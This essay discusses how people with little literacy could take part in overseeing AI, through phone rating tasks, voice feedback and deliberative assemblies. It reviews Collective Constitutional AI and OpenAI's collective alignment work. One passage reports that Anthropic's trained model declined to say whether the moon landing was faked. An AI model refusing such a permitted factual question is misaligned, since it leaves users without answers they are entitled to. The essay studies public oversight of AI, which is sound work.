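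Rating tasks use many abstract categories, and someone who has never filled in a questionnaire may not know how to answer "How harmful is this answer, from 1 to 7?" Medhi Thies repeats other researchers' advice to avoid such scales with people who read little. A concrete question, such as "Would you give your child this medicine after hearing this?", is likely to work better.

Training examples also need to be close to the real task. In another experiment that Medhi Thies reports, 56 people watched videos about using a vacuum cleaner and then tried it themselves. Everyone did worse when the task differed from the one in the video. Showing a second model of vacuum cleaner helped those who read well to adapt, but did not measurably help the others. A new rater who has practised on a question about wheat may therefore need more practice before judging one about a loan.

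### Rating two answers by ear

Suppose a cotton farmer who can't read takes a paid rating job by phone. She hears a question from someone whose cotton has mealy bugs, followed by two answers of 200 words each. At 150 words a minute, each answer takes

200 / 150 = 1.33 minutes, or 80 seconds.

If a rater hears two 200-word answers at 150 words a minute, plus 20 seconds of question and instructions, she has to listen for three minutes before she can choose. Someone reading 240 words a minute would finish both answers in 100 seconds and could then look back at any line. Some InstructGPT raters ranked nine written answers at a time, and listening to nine answers of this length would take 12 minutes.

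A farmer listening to two answers hears in the first that she should mix 2 millilitres of pesticide into each litre of water. Eighty seconds later, after advice about pruning and ants, she hears in the second that she should put 20 millilitres into a 10-litre tank. The doses are the same, but to notice this she has to remember the first one and divide 20 by 10. If she remembers only "2" and "20", she may reject the second answer as dangerously strong.

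She could ask to hear the first answer again, but that takes another 80 seconds unless she can jump to the right sentence. Avaaj Otalo's designers initially left out a way to skip messages to keep the menus simple, but some callers asked for one. Each extra command speeds up listening for people who learn it, but gives everyone else more to remember.

Order can also affect the result. Suppose 60% of listeners would prefer answer A if they remembered both, but a fifth of all listeners forget the first answer and choose whichever came last. If A always comes first, its share is

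0.8 × 60% = 48%,

so it loses. If A always comes second, its share is (0.8 × 60%) + 20% = 68%. Playing each order to half the listeners gives 58%, which names the right winner but makes the preference look weaker than it is. In practice, some listeners may favour the first answer instead. Either way, the developer has to vary the order and record which one each person heard.

### Easier questions to ask by phone

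Shorter answers are the simplest remedy. PRISM's 50-word limit would cut each answer to 20 seconds, so the farmer could hear both in 40. But she would no longer be judging the long answers that many users get. Someone also has to decide what to cut, and may start with a warning to wear gloves.

A developer can instead play each listener only one answer and ask whether she would follow it, so that she doesn't have to compare two answers from memory. One group hears answer A, another hears answer B, and the developer compares the shares who say yes. This takes more people than having each listener compare both answers. With 100 listeners in each group and opinion fairly evenly split, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many listeners.

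To check whether a user understood, the developer can ask her to retell the advice: "What would you put in the tank, and how much?" A benefits office could test its letters similarly. But somebody has to interpret the replies. Medhi Thies reports on an automated phone survey of Indian job seekers in which all the errors occurred in free speech and long numbers, and none in multiple-choice questions. Short spoken choices can be misrecognised too. In *Voice of India*, Amazon's recogniser got 19% of words wrong in clips under two seconds, compared with 10% in clips over five, so pressing a key may be the best way to choose an option.

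People could also describe what happened to them instead of choosing between answers. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when an AI model's response didn't fit the situation, noting what they had wanted, what went wrong and what they did next. The researchers typed their entries, but a farmer could leave the same kind of account as a voice message, such as "I mixed what it told me to, and two days later the leaves turned brown."

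A rater comparing two answers would never learn about those leaves. Of all the designs, this one probably makes the best use of what the farmer knows, and it doesn't require her to use abstract categories. It still can't show the advice was wrong, because hot weather can also scorch leaves. An agronomist would have to follow up, and the developer would need some way to hear from people who don't volunteer their stories.

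### When an AI passes on the complaint

A developer with thousands of voice messages in 15 languages is unlikely to listen to them all. It will probably have a model transcribe, translate and summarize them, so it would be reading an AI's version of judgments that were meant to check an AI.

If a recogniser confuses the Hindi words for "medicine" and "claim", the farmer's message might become "the claim burned my leaves". A summary may omit this as nonsense or replace it with a sensible guess. Singh and colleagues point out that a language model answers fluently even when the transcript is wrong, so nothing warns the farmer or the service. If the same model gave the original advice and had learned a wrong dose, it might also treat the farmer's account as the mistake and "correct" it.

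Errors add up across the steps. If transcription, translation and summary each preserve the point of a message 92% of the time, independently of one another, the point survives all three only 78% of the time. Errors are worse when they affect some languages more than others, because they change whose complaints are heard. Suppose Hindi and Maithili speakers each leave 100 messages, and the system loses 5 of the Hindi ones and 25 of the Maithili ones. Hindi speakers then account for 95 of the remaining 170, or 56%, and their problems look more common than they are.

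People who pass on messages also alter them. When Singh and colleagues checked human transcribers' work on 825 recordings, they found 183 in which the transcriber had added a standard spelling beside what the farmer said. The transcribers had understood the intended word, and the farmer's original wording might have been lost if a rule hadn't required them to write down both versions. In 47 of 157 recordings with several speakers, the single-line transcript included somebody else's words. Written feedback excludes people who can't write. The risk that AI go-betweens will alter messages is therefore a reason to check their work rather than to stop using them.

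The most direct check is to read the summary back and ask the caller whether it is right. FormBharo doesn't usually do this. Its replies are designed not to repeat the caller's answer, which keeps the call short but gives her no chance to notice a mistake. Dalmia and colleagues accept that wider use would require a way to confirm or correct what the system has recorded. For feedback on an AI, the system should read back the final summary in the caller's language, because an accurate transcript could still be summarized badly. Even then, someone afraid of looking foolish may agree with whatever she hears.

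The developer should also have people who know the local dialect compare a random sample of recordings with their summaries, and the sample should include enough recordings in each language. If 5% of the summaries in each language are badly wrong, a check of 100 will almost certainly find at least one. But if those 100 are spread over 15 languages, each language gets about seven, and the chance of finding no bad summary in a given language is 0.95^7, or about 70%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 recordings per language.

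All of this requires the developer to keep the recordings, which also lets it transcribe old messages again when speech recognition improves. But a voice can identify a person, and many recordings include relatives who never agreed to take part. The developer could limit the risk by restricting access, setting a date for deletion and letting callers erase a message by phone.

Some services might do better with a human operator. Medhi and colleagues had 13 health workers and hospital staff, all of whom could read, report patient data by electronic form, by text message or by speaking to an operator. The error rate with the operator was 0.45%, about a tenth of the rate for the other two methods. An operator can also ask a confused caller what she means. Medhi and colleagues found operators affordable in India, but they would cost far more in countries with higher wages.

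### Using AI, supplying speech and overseeing AI

People who read little can already use AI by voice, at least in some languages. FarmerChat has answered millions of questions from hundreds of thousands of farmers, who can speak, type or send a photograph. But their use of the service doesn't change how it behaves unless somebody studies their questions and acts on them.

Supplying speech data is probably the easiest role to open to people who read little, because contributors don't have to understand an AI's answer. *ELR-1000* (2025) describes how rural people in India used an app called Karya to document their cooking in endangered languages. They took photos first and added written or spoken explanations later, so as not to interrupt the cooking. The app was designed for first-time digital workers with little schooling. It gave instructions through icons and speech, worked offline and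 let people correct a recording before they submitted it. Such recordings can help AI models handle a neglected language, but the people who make them don't decide what a model should say in it.

FormBharo comes a little closer to oversight, since mothers and health workers tested it and gave feedback. But its accuracy figures come from simulated calls, and neither it nor FarmerChat was designed for callers to compare AI answers. These projects are good evidence that people who read little can take part by phone, but much weaker evidence of how well they would rate answers.

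Voice interfaces seem best suited to catching faults that people have experienced themselves, and to finding out whether they can understand and follow an answer. They could also collect preferences between short replies, such as two ways of breaking bad news. They are poorly suited to checking a long argument or comparing sets of figures. Someone who struggles to do that on paper will usually find it harder by ear, and if an AI summarized the material, someone would still have to check that the summary was right.

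Setting rules is even harder over the phone. A caller can say that a chatbot should have warned her about a pesticide, but a rule about warnings also affects people who find them patronising, and she won't hear from them on a line that only records messages. Cooper and Zafiroglu make a similar criticism of ChatGPT's feedback features, which encourage quick comments from individuals and discourage discussion among users. A spoken version of the thumbs-down button would have the same problem. Avaaj Otalo partly avoided it because callers could hear and answer one another, although they discussed farming and not how the service should work.

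## Whether deliberation can widen oversight

A mini-public is a group chosen by lot to resemble a population, which learns about an issue, discusses it and gives a view. Members can hear from others in the group whom the same rule would affect differently. They can do nearly all of this by listening and talking, so people who read little could take part. AI developers have borrowed some of these ideas, but in two of their largest consultations participants read text and answered without any discussion.

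### From a lottery to a final judgment

Researchers have tried one kind of mini-public, the Deliberative Poll, with people who had little or no schooling. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes two polls that Makerere University ran near Mount Elgon in Uganda, where most people farm for a living and floods and rock slides are common.

The team picked households at random, then one person at random from each. An interviewer visited these people at home, asked how important they thought each of 36 proposals was, and invited them to a two-day event. They received a payment and their transport costs.

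When many people refuse such an invitation, those who accept may not resemble the population. Organisers can correct for this with a second lottery among the volunteers. Suppose 30% of adults left school early, and organisers write to 10,000 people. If 2% of the early leavers and 6% of everyone else accept, 60 early leavers and 420 others volunteer. A plain draw of 100 volunteers would include only 12 or 13 early leavers. To match the population, the organisers can instead draw 30 people from the 60 and 70 from the 420. The panel then has the right share of early leavers, but those who accepted may be more confident than those who didn't.

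Before the discussion, everyone gets the same briefing, with arguments for and against the proposals. A committee of academics, officials and charities prepares it. Participants then join random groups of 10 to 15, each with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating and asks for opposing views. The groups come together to question a panel of experts and policymakers. At the end, each person answers the first questionnaire again in confidence. Participants don't have to agree on a joint statement.

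An ordinary poll and a paid rating job leave out most of these steps.

| | Opinion poll | Paid rating of AI answers | Deliberative Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A random sample, if the pollster does it well | People who apply and pass a test | A random sample |
| What they learn first | Usually nothing | The developer's instructions | Arguments on each side and experts' answers |
| Whether they discuss it | No | Seldom | Yes, in small groups |
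| What they produce | First impressions | Preference data | Ratings of policies, before and after |

Moderators must not give their own opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which people had chosen to attend and discussion leaders could argue for whatever they liked. The leaders' views had an extremely strong effect on what the groups decided.

### Deliberating without reading

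In the two Ugandan districts, Bududa and Butaleja, about two-thirds of participants had only primary education or none. The organisers briefed participants by video and interviewed everyone aloud, so nobody had to read or fill in a form.

Of the 221 people the team approached in Bududa, 201 (91%) completed both days, and the completion rate in Butaleja was 89%. Community leaders supported the events, and the subject mattered to people whose homes could flood. About 10% of the Bududa participants had never been to school. Even if all 20 people who refused or dropped out had no schooling, the share among everyone approached would have been only about 18%. The samples included too many men, which Fishkin and colleagues call a serious distortion.

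Participants changed their minds on some practical questions. The table gives the share of Butaleja participants who rated each proposal above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ban settlement in high-risk areas | 46% | 67% |
| Give disaster warnings by siren | 79% | 92% |
| Give disaster warnings by text message | 60% | 42% |
| Make communities responsible for clearing silt from riverbeds | 55% | 42% |

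Fishkin and colleagues suspect that sirens gained support and text messages lost it because power and phone signals are unreliable. Support for clearing silt fell as people realised how much machinery it would take. But in Bududa, support for clearing silt rose from 52% to 64%, so the event didn't push everyone towards the same answer.

Ratings changed significantly on 11 of the 36 proposals in Bududa, when chance alone would produce about two (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). The published figures don't separate participants by schooling. But if only the 35% of Butaleja participants who had gone beyond primary school changed their minds about risky settlements, at least 60% of them must have switched (21 / 35). It is much more likely that less-schooled participants changed their minds too.

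Groups can also change their minds for bad reasons. People who already lean one way can hear mostly arguments for their side, feel pressure to conform and end up more extreme. In an American study that Fishkin and colleagues cite, this happened in 80% of cases in liberal Boulder and 93% in conservative Colorado Springs. In Uganda it happened 54% of the time in one district and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected by chance.

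Educated members could also dominate the discussion, as they have in some juries. Fishkin and colleagues checked whether each small group's average rating moved towards the view that its more educated members had started with. It did so 24% of the time in Bududa and 42% in Butaleja. If educated people had been imposing their views, both figures should have been well above half. This is good evidence that they didn't, but it doesn't show whether they did most of the talking, since a group can ignore its most talkative member. The researchers didn't report how long anyone spoke.

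*How deliberative designs empower citizens' voices* (Chen, 2020) examines what people said at a similar event in Tamale, Ghana. Over two days in January 2015, 208 residents discussed water, sanitation and food. About 28% had never been to school, a third could not read, and only 4% had a degree. A 21-minute video replaced the written briefing. It featured a professor and several officials, as well as a nurse, a market trader, a toilet attendant and a man who recycled water at his car wash. Moderators followed local custom by calling participants "brother" and "sister".

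One question was whether farmers should water vegetables with waste from toilets, which produces more food but can spread disease. A participant who opposed a ban said that people ate such vegetables all the time without harm and that they were cheaper, while another blamed the practice for cholera. A rater working alone might share the first participant's view and never hear it challenged. In this discussion someone did challenge it, and average support for using only clean water rose from 9.0 to 9.5 out of 10.

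Participants also improved on the proposals. Some worried that people would run away with the loans the video recommended for mothers, and suggested "susu" centres, where people save their own money. Others said that keeping poultry would pay only if farming officers taught them how.

Chen coded 422 contributions from two of the small groups by hand. Of the 320 that expressed an opinion, 90% gave a reason, though the standard was lenient, since "we can sell some of the produce" counts as a reason for growing vegetables at home. Only 38 contributions, or 9%, replied to someone else, and nearly all of those had some substance. People in Tamale were clearly able to argue for a view, but the transcripts contain less evidence that they argued with each other. Chen does not break the results down by schooling.

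Neither event's published results include a test of knowledge, so changes of opinion have to serve as an imperfect measure of learning. Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that the Tamale poll had no control group, but they think outside events are unlikely to have changed people's views. Participants could still have given higher ratings the second time because they had enjoyed the weekend and wanted to please their hosts, though that wouldn't explain why support for text-message warnings fell in Uganda.

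Participants in both countries seem to have understood what they were judging, but their power was limited. Ugandan officials had been merging small clinics and schools into bigger, better ones. Participants wanted clinics and schools close to home, because sick people couldn't travel far and parents feared that girls would be attacked on a long walk to school. Officials were receptive. In Tamale, the head of the city assembly promised to work on water and sanitation in schools, and his successor spoke of setting money aside. Chen had no policy documents to show whether officials kept these promises.

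### Writing principles for a language model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the best-known AI experiment of this kind. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco group, had the public write a constitution for a model. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by education.

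The researchers excluded anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, they had trouble with the data even after trying other ways to explain the subject. They argued that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people who read little news are probably over-represented among the 42% who hadn't.

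Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and statements too badly phrased to understand. They repaired wording where they could, for instance by turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users.

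Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

This protects a minority that votes as a bloc. Suppose group A contains 70% of participants and group B the other 30%. If 98% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, it has 90% support overall but scores 0.69. If 90% of A and 82% of B agree, overall support is lower, at 88%, but the score is 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify.

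The formula protects people much less when their views don't form one of the two groups. Suppose people who read little make up a tenth of each group, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and balance, and mostly described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. Unlike Anthropic's version, the public's also emphasised answers that suit people with disabilities and are "most easily understandable", even though the sample left out many of the people least familiar with AI.

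Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability and age. The models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Paid raters found them equally helpful but preferred Anthropic's on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while Anthropic's declined to answer.

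These results show that public principles can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the model does what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and they didn't test whether its answers were easier to understand. They also recruited separate raters to compare the models, and did not ask the study's 1,002 participants whether they liked the result.

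Participants could therefore change a model, though an experimental one. It is less clear how well they understood their choices. They voted on general statements without discussing them or seeing examples of how a model might apply them. The researchers list both gaps as things to improve. The model was also left to settle conflicts between principles, so nobody had to decide what to do when the most understandable answer is not the most accurate.

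In OpenAI's recorded talk *Collective Alignment* (2024), Kevin Feng of the University of Washington explains that examples can reveal problems with a rule that sounds fair. A rule that a model should consider both sides of a political issue doesn't fit when a Canadian asks how the Greens' carbon policy compares with those of three other parties. A person who has never used a chatbot could follow that example more easily than the general rule.

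### Ten experiments in finding agreement

Feng's team was one of ten that OpenAI paid to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), almost all of the ten used AI in their processes, for example to transcribe speech or combine what people had said.

A team called Collective Dialogues had AI draft policy clauses from participants' discussions. Experts edited the clauses, and participants voted on the result. The software looked for wording that opposing groups supported. Every guideline the American participants produced, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of each group: Democrats, Republicans and independents. Participants tended to trust the process more when people took part in it alongside the AI.

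Looking for common ground can shut out minorities with strong views. In every session, a few people felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, and they lost every vote. Another project, Inclusive.AI, let people spread voting tokens across statements to show how much they cared about each. This helps a small group with intense feelings, but dividing tokens is harder than saying yes or no.

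The teams struggled to find people who were not already online. Some found that participants recruited through the internet were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more approving of how models behaved in general. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held some of its discussions in person, but speech recognition worked badly in Tagalog and two other major languages, and software that merges opinions can't include remarks that were never transcribed.

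Human interpreters can let people take part without knowing English. Fishkin and colleagues mention a Europe-wide event in Brussels where people deliberated in 22 languages with simultaneous interpretation, though it was probably expensive.

### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to bring public views into its models' rules. Its largest published effort is a study of roughly 1,000 English readers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used their answers.

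Participants ranked replies to contentious requests and explained their choices without seeing the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies by following the rulebook. On average, participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

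The 80% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If it counts pairs of replies, two people ranking at random would agree half the time. OpenAI also notes that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from general human preferences the model had already learned rather than from the rulebook.

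OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model searched for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read people's reasons and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognize indirect hints of suicide, a point the automated method missed.

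OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, quotes a change to the rule on political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive content, while the new one allows content for a broad audience, whatever topic, politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular groups or people, and many wanted it to write erotica for adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal at the time, citing the danger of mass political targeting for the first and the need for better safeguards for the second.

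OpenAI distinguishes clarifying a principle it already holds from changing it. The persuasion rule looks like a clarification. On tailored messages, many participants wanted something OpenAI did not, and OpenAI kept its position. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, similarly concludes that providers still largely decide the fundamental values.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument against tailored political messages. Participants had judged one reply at a time, and a reply that looks harmless alone could be dangerous if a campaign sent a million versions of it. But a briefing could have explained this risk to participants. Instead, the staff who reviewed the proposals weighed public preferences against such risks without the public taking part in that deliberation. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had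 meant.

On the two conditions for meaningful oversight, participants probably understood the replies they ranked but not what effects a general rule would have, and they could change the rulebook only where staff agreed. The later CoVal project recorded participants' reasons in more detail but gave them no more power.

### A spoken assembly on a rule for AI

Nobody appears to have run an event like Tamale's on how a chatbot should behave. The data problems in Huang and colleagues' pilots suggest that such an event might fail with people who know little about AI. Many people have never seen a chatbot, whereas Ugandan farmers had lived through floods and knew how often the phone network failed. But the pilots required people to read a website, so two days of video, conversation and questions would be a much better test.

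For the rule on tailored political messages, the briefing video could show a chatbot writing one letter for all voters, then a different letter for each of three neighbours, including one that plays on a widow's fear of losing her pension. A campaign worker could explain that tailoring helps a small party reach people who would find a general message boring, and a researcher could explain what happens when every voter gets a different promise. Participants would question both speakers before discussing the rule in groups.

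Most people would find it easier to judge the letter to the widow than a sentence about "unique characteristics of an individual". Unlike OpenAI's participants, they would also hear about the effect on an election.

With 200 participants, of whom 60 had little schooling, the organisers could report that group's views separately. The margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.127,

or about 13 percentage points either way. That is too wide to detect small differences from everyone else, but narrow enough to notice if most of the group rejected a rule that the rest supported.

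### Cost and speed

An event like this costs far more per judgment than paid rating. Suppose 200 people attend for 16 hours each and earn $28 an hour, the lowest rate in Community Alignment. Their pay alone comes to

200 × 16 × $28 = $89,600.

Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10, so the same money would buy about 9,000 to 90,000 comparisons. Moderators, travel, childcare and a good video would add a lot to the cost of deliberation.

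Spending this much would make sense for writing a rule, which a model applies to every relevant conversation, but not for ranking ordinary answers. A large developer could afford several such events a year. Even if the full event cost three times the participants' pay, the total would be about $270,000, roughly half of what Lambert calls a modest contract for preference data.

The slowness of deliberation is a harder problem. OpenAI usually writes its rulebook to describe the behaviour it wants from its models up to three months ahead. The Ugandan team had to hold focus groups, convene an advisory committee, make a video and visit more than 400 people at home. By the time an assembly reported, the model it had studied might be out of date.

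Assemblies suit questions that will outlast any one model, such as whether a chatbot should write a different promise for every voter. Staff can deal with the details of a particular release. However, several of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion often changed, sometimes from day to day. Participants seemed to expect this, and on average 85% supported a clause calling for regular updates to whatever policy they had chosen.

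### Who sets the agenda, and who gets the credit

Whoever chooses the questions can decide much of the outcome. OpenAI selected the requests that its participants saw. In Uganda, an advisory committee wrote the 36 proposals, and participants could only rate them. Huang and colleagues let people write their own statements but removed some as irrelevant, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. They had a technical reason, because principles for choosing between answers can't give a model the ability to call the police. But Anthropic could have considered the request separately, since it is a view about AI even if it doesn't fit the training method.

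Organisers can reduce this problem by leaving room for participants' own proposals, such as the savings centres that people in Tamale suggested. They can also publish what they removed. Huang and colleagues released their data, which at least lets outsiders examine their choices. A more thorough solution is to have someone other than the developer run the event. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of both AI companies and national governments, and decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to inform international talks on AI and was helping to design some of these assemblies in September 2026.

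When a deliberation is independent, a company is less able to steer the result but can ignore it more easily. OpenAI's own consultation changed some wording in a rulebook that its models follow. An outside assembly would need government backing, or a promise from the developer, to have the same effect.

Critics may also suspect that companies consult the public mainly to look good. In the OpenAI talk, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team responsible, said that no small group can be trusted to choose for humanity. He also said that public input could benefit OpenAI by increasing trust, helping it sell to local markets, and keeping its models from provoking legislators into harsher measures.

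A company can learn from a public consultation even if it also wants publicity. Its motives matter less than how it responds when the public wants something it doesn't. OpenAI published the proposals it rejected as well as those it adopted, and released the participants' answers, which a company interested only in publicity would have less reason to do. It could go further by promising in advance to adopt certain kinds of recommendation or explain publicly why it refused, starting with its models' default behaviour, such as tone, which users can already change. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to alter the rules with the highest authority, which is sensible for rules against helping to build weapons.

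### A standing panel or a single event

A single event gives people little time to learn about an unfamiliar subject, and it ends before anyone acts on their advice. A standing panel that met several times a year could learn how models work, respond faster when a developer wants to change a rule, and try the new model to see whether it does what the panel asked. Neither Huang and colleagues' participants nor OpenAI's had that chance.

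Panels also lose members, and the losses can undo the work of the lottery. Suppose 30% of a panel left school early, and 10% of them drop out after each meeting, compared with 3% of everyone else. After six rounds of losses, their share of the remaining members is

(30 × 0.9^6) / (30 × 0.9^6 + 70 × 0.97^6) = 15.9 / 74.3 = 21%.

Paying people properly, covering their travel and ringing them before each meeting should slow this down. Organisers also need a reserve list, so that if an early school leaver drops out, another can take their place.

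Members who stay for years may also stop resembling the public, because they pick up the developer's vocabulary, get to know its staff and begin to see why things are difficult. A panelist who once asked why the chatbot's answers were so long may come to accept that they have to be. Replacing members regularly limits this. If a panel of 120 replaces 30 members every three months, each serves for a year, and at any meeting 90 people have attended before and can help the newcomers.

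Organisers can also hold a series of events on different subjects. Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that about 65 Brussels residents are taking part in the region's fourth citizens' assembly on climate in autumn 2026. The subject this time is responsible digital technology, and the members will make recommendations to the regional government. Repeating the exercise lets organisers use what they have learned about recruiting and briefing people.

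For a chatbot's rulebook, a large assembly could set general principles every year or two, and a smaller panel drawn from it could check how the developer applied them. The panel would be cheaper to run and quicker to consult. If it approved something the assembly had rejected, the next assembly could overrule the panel.
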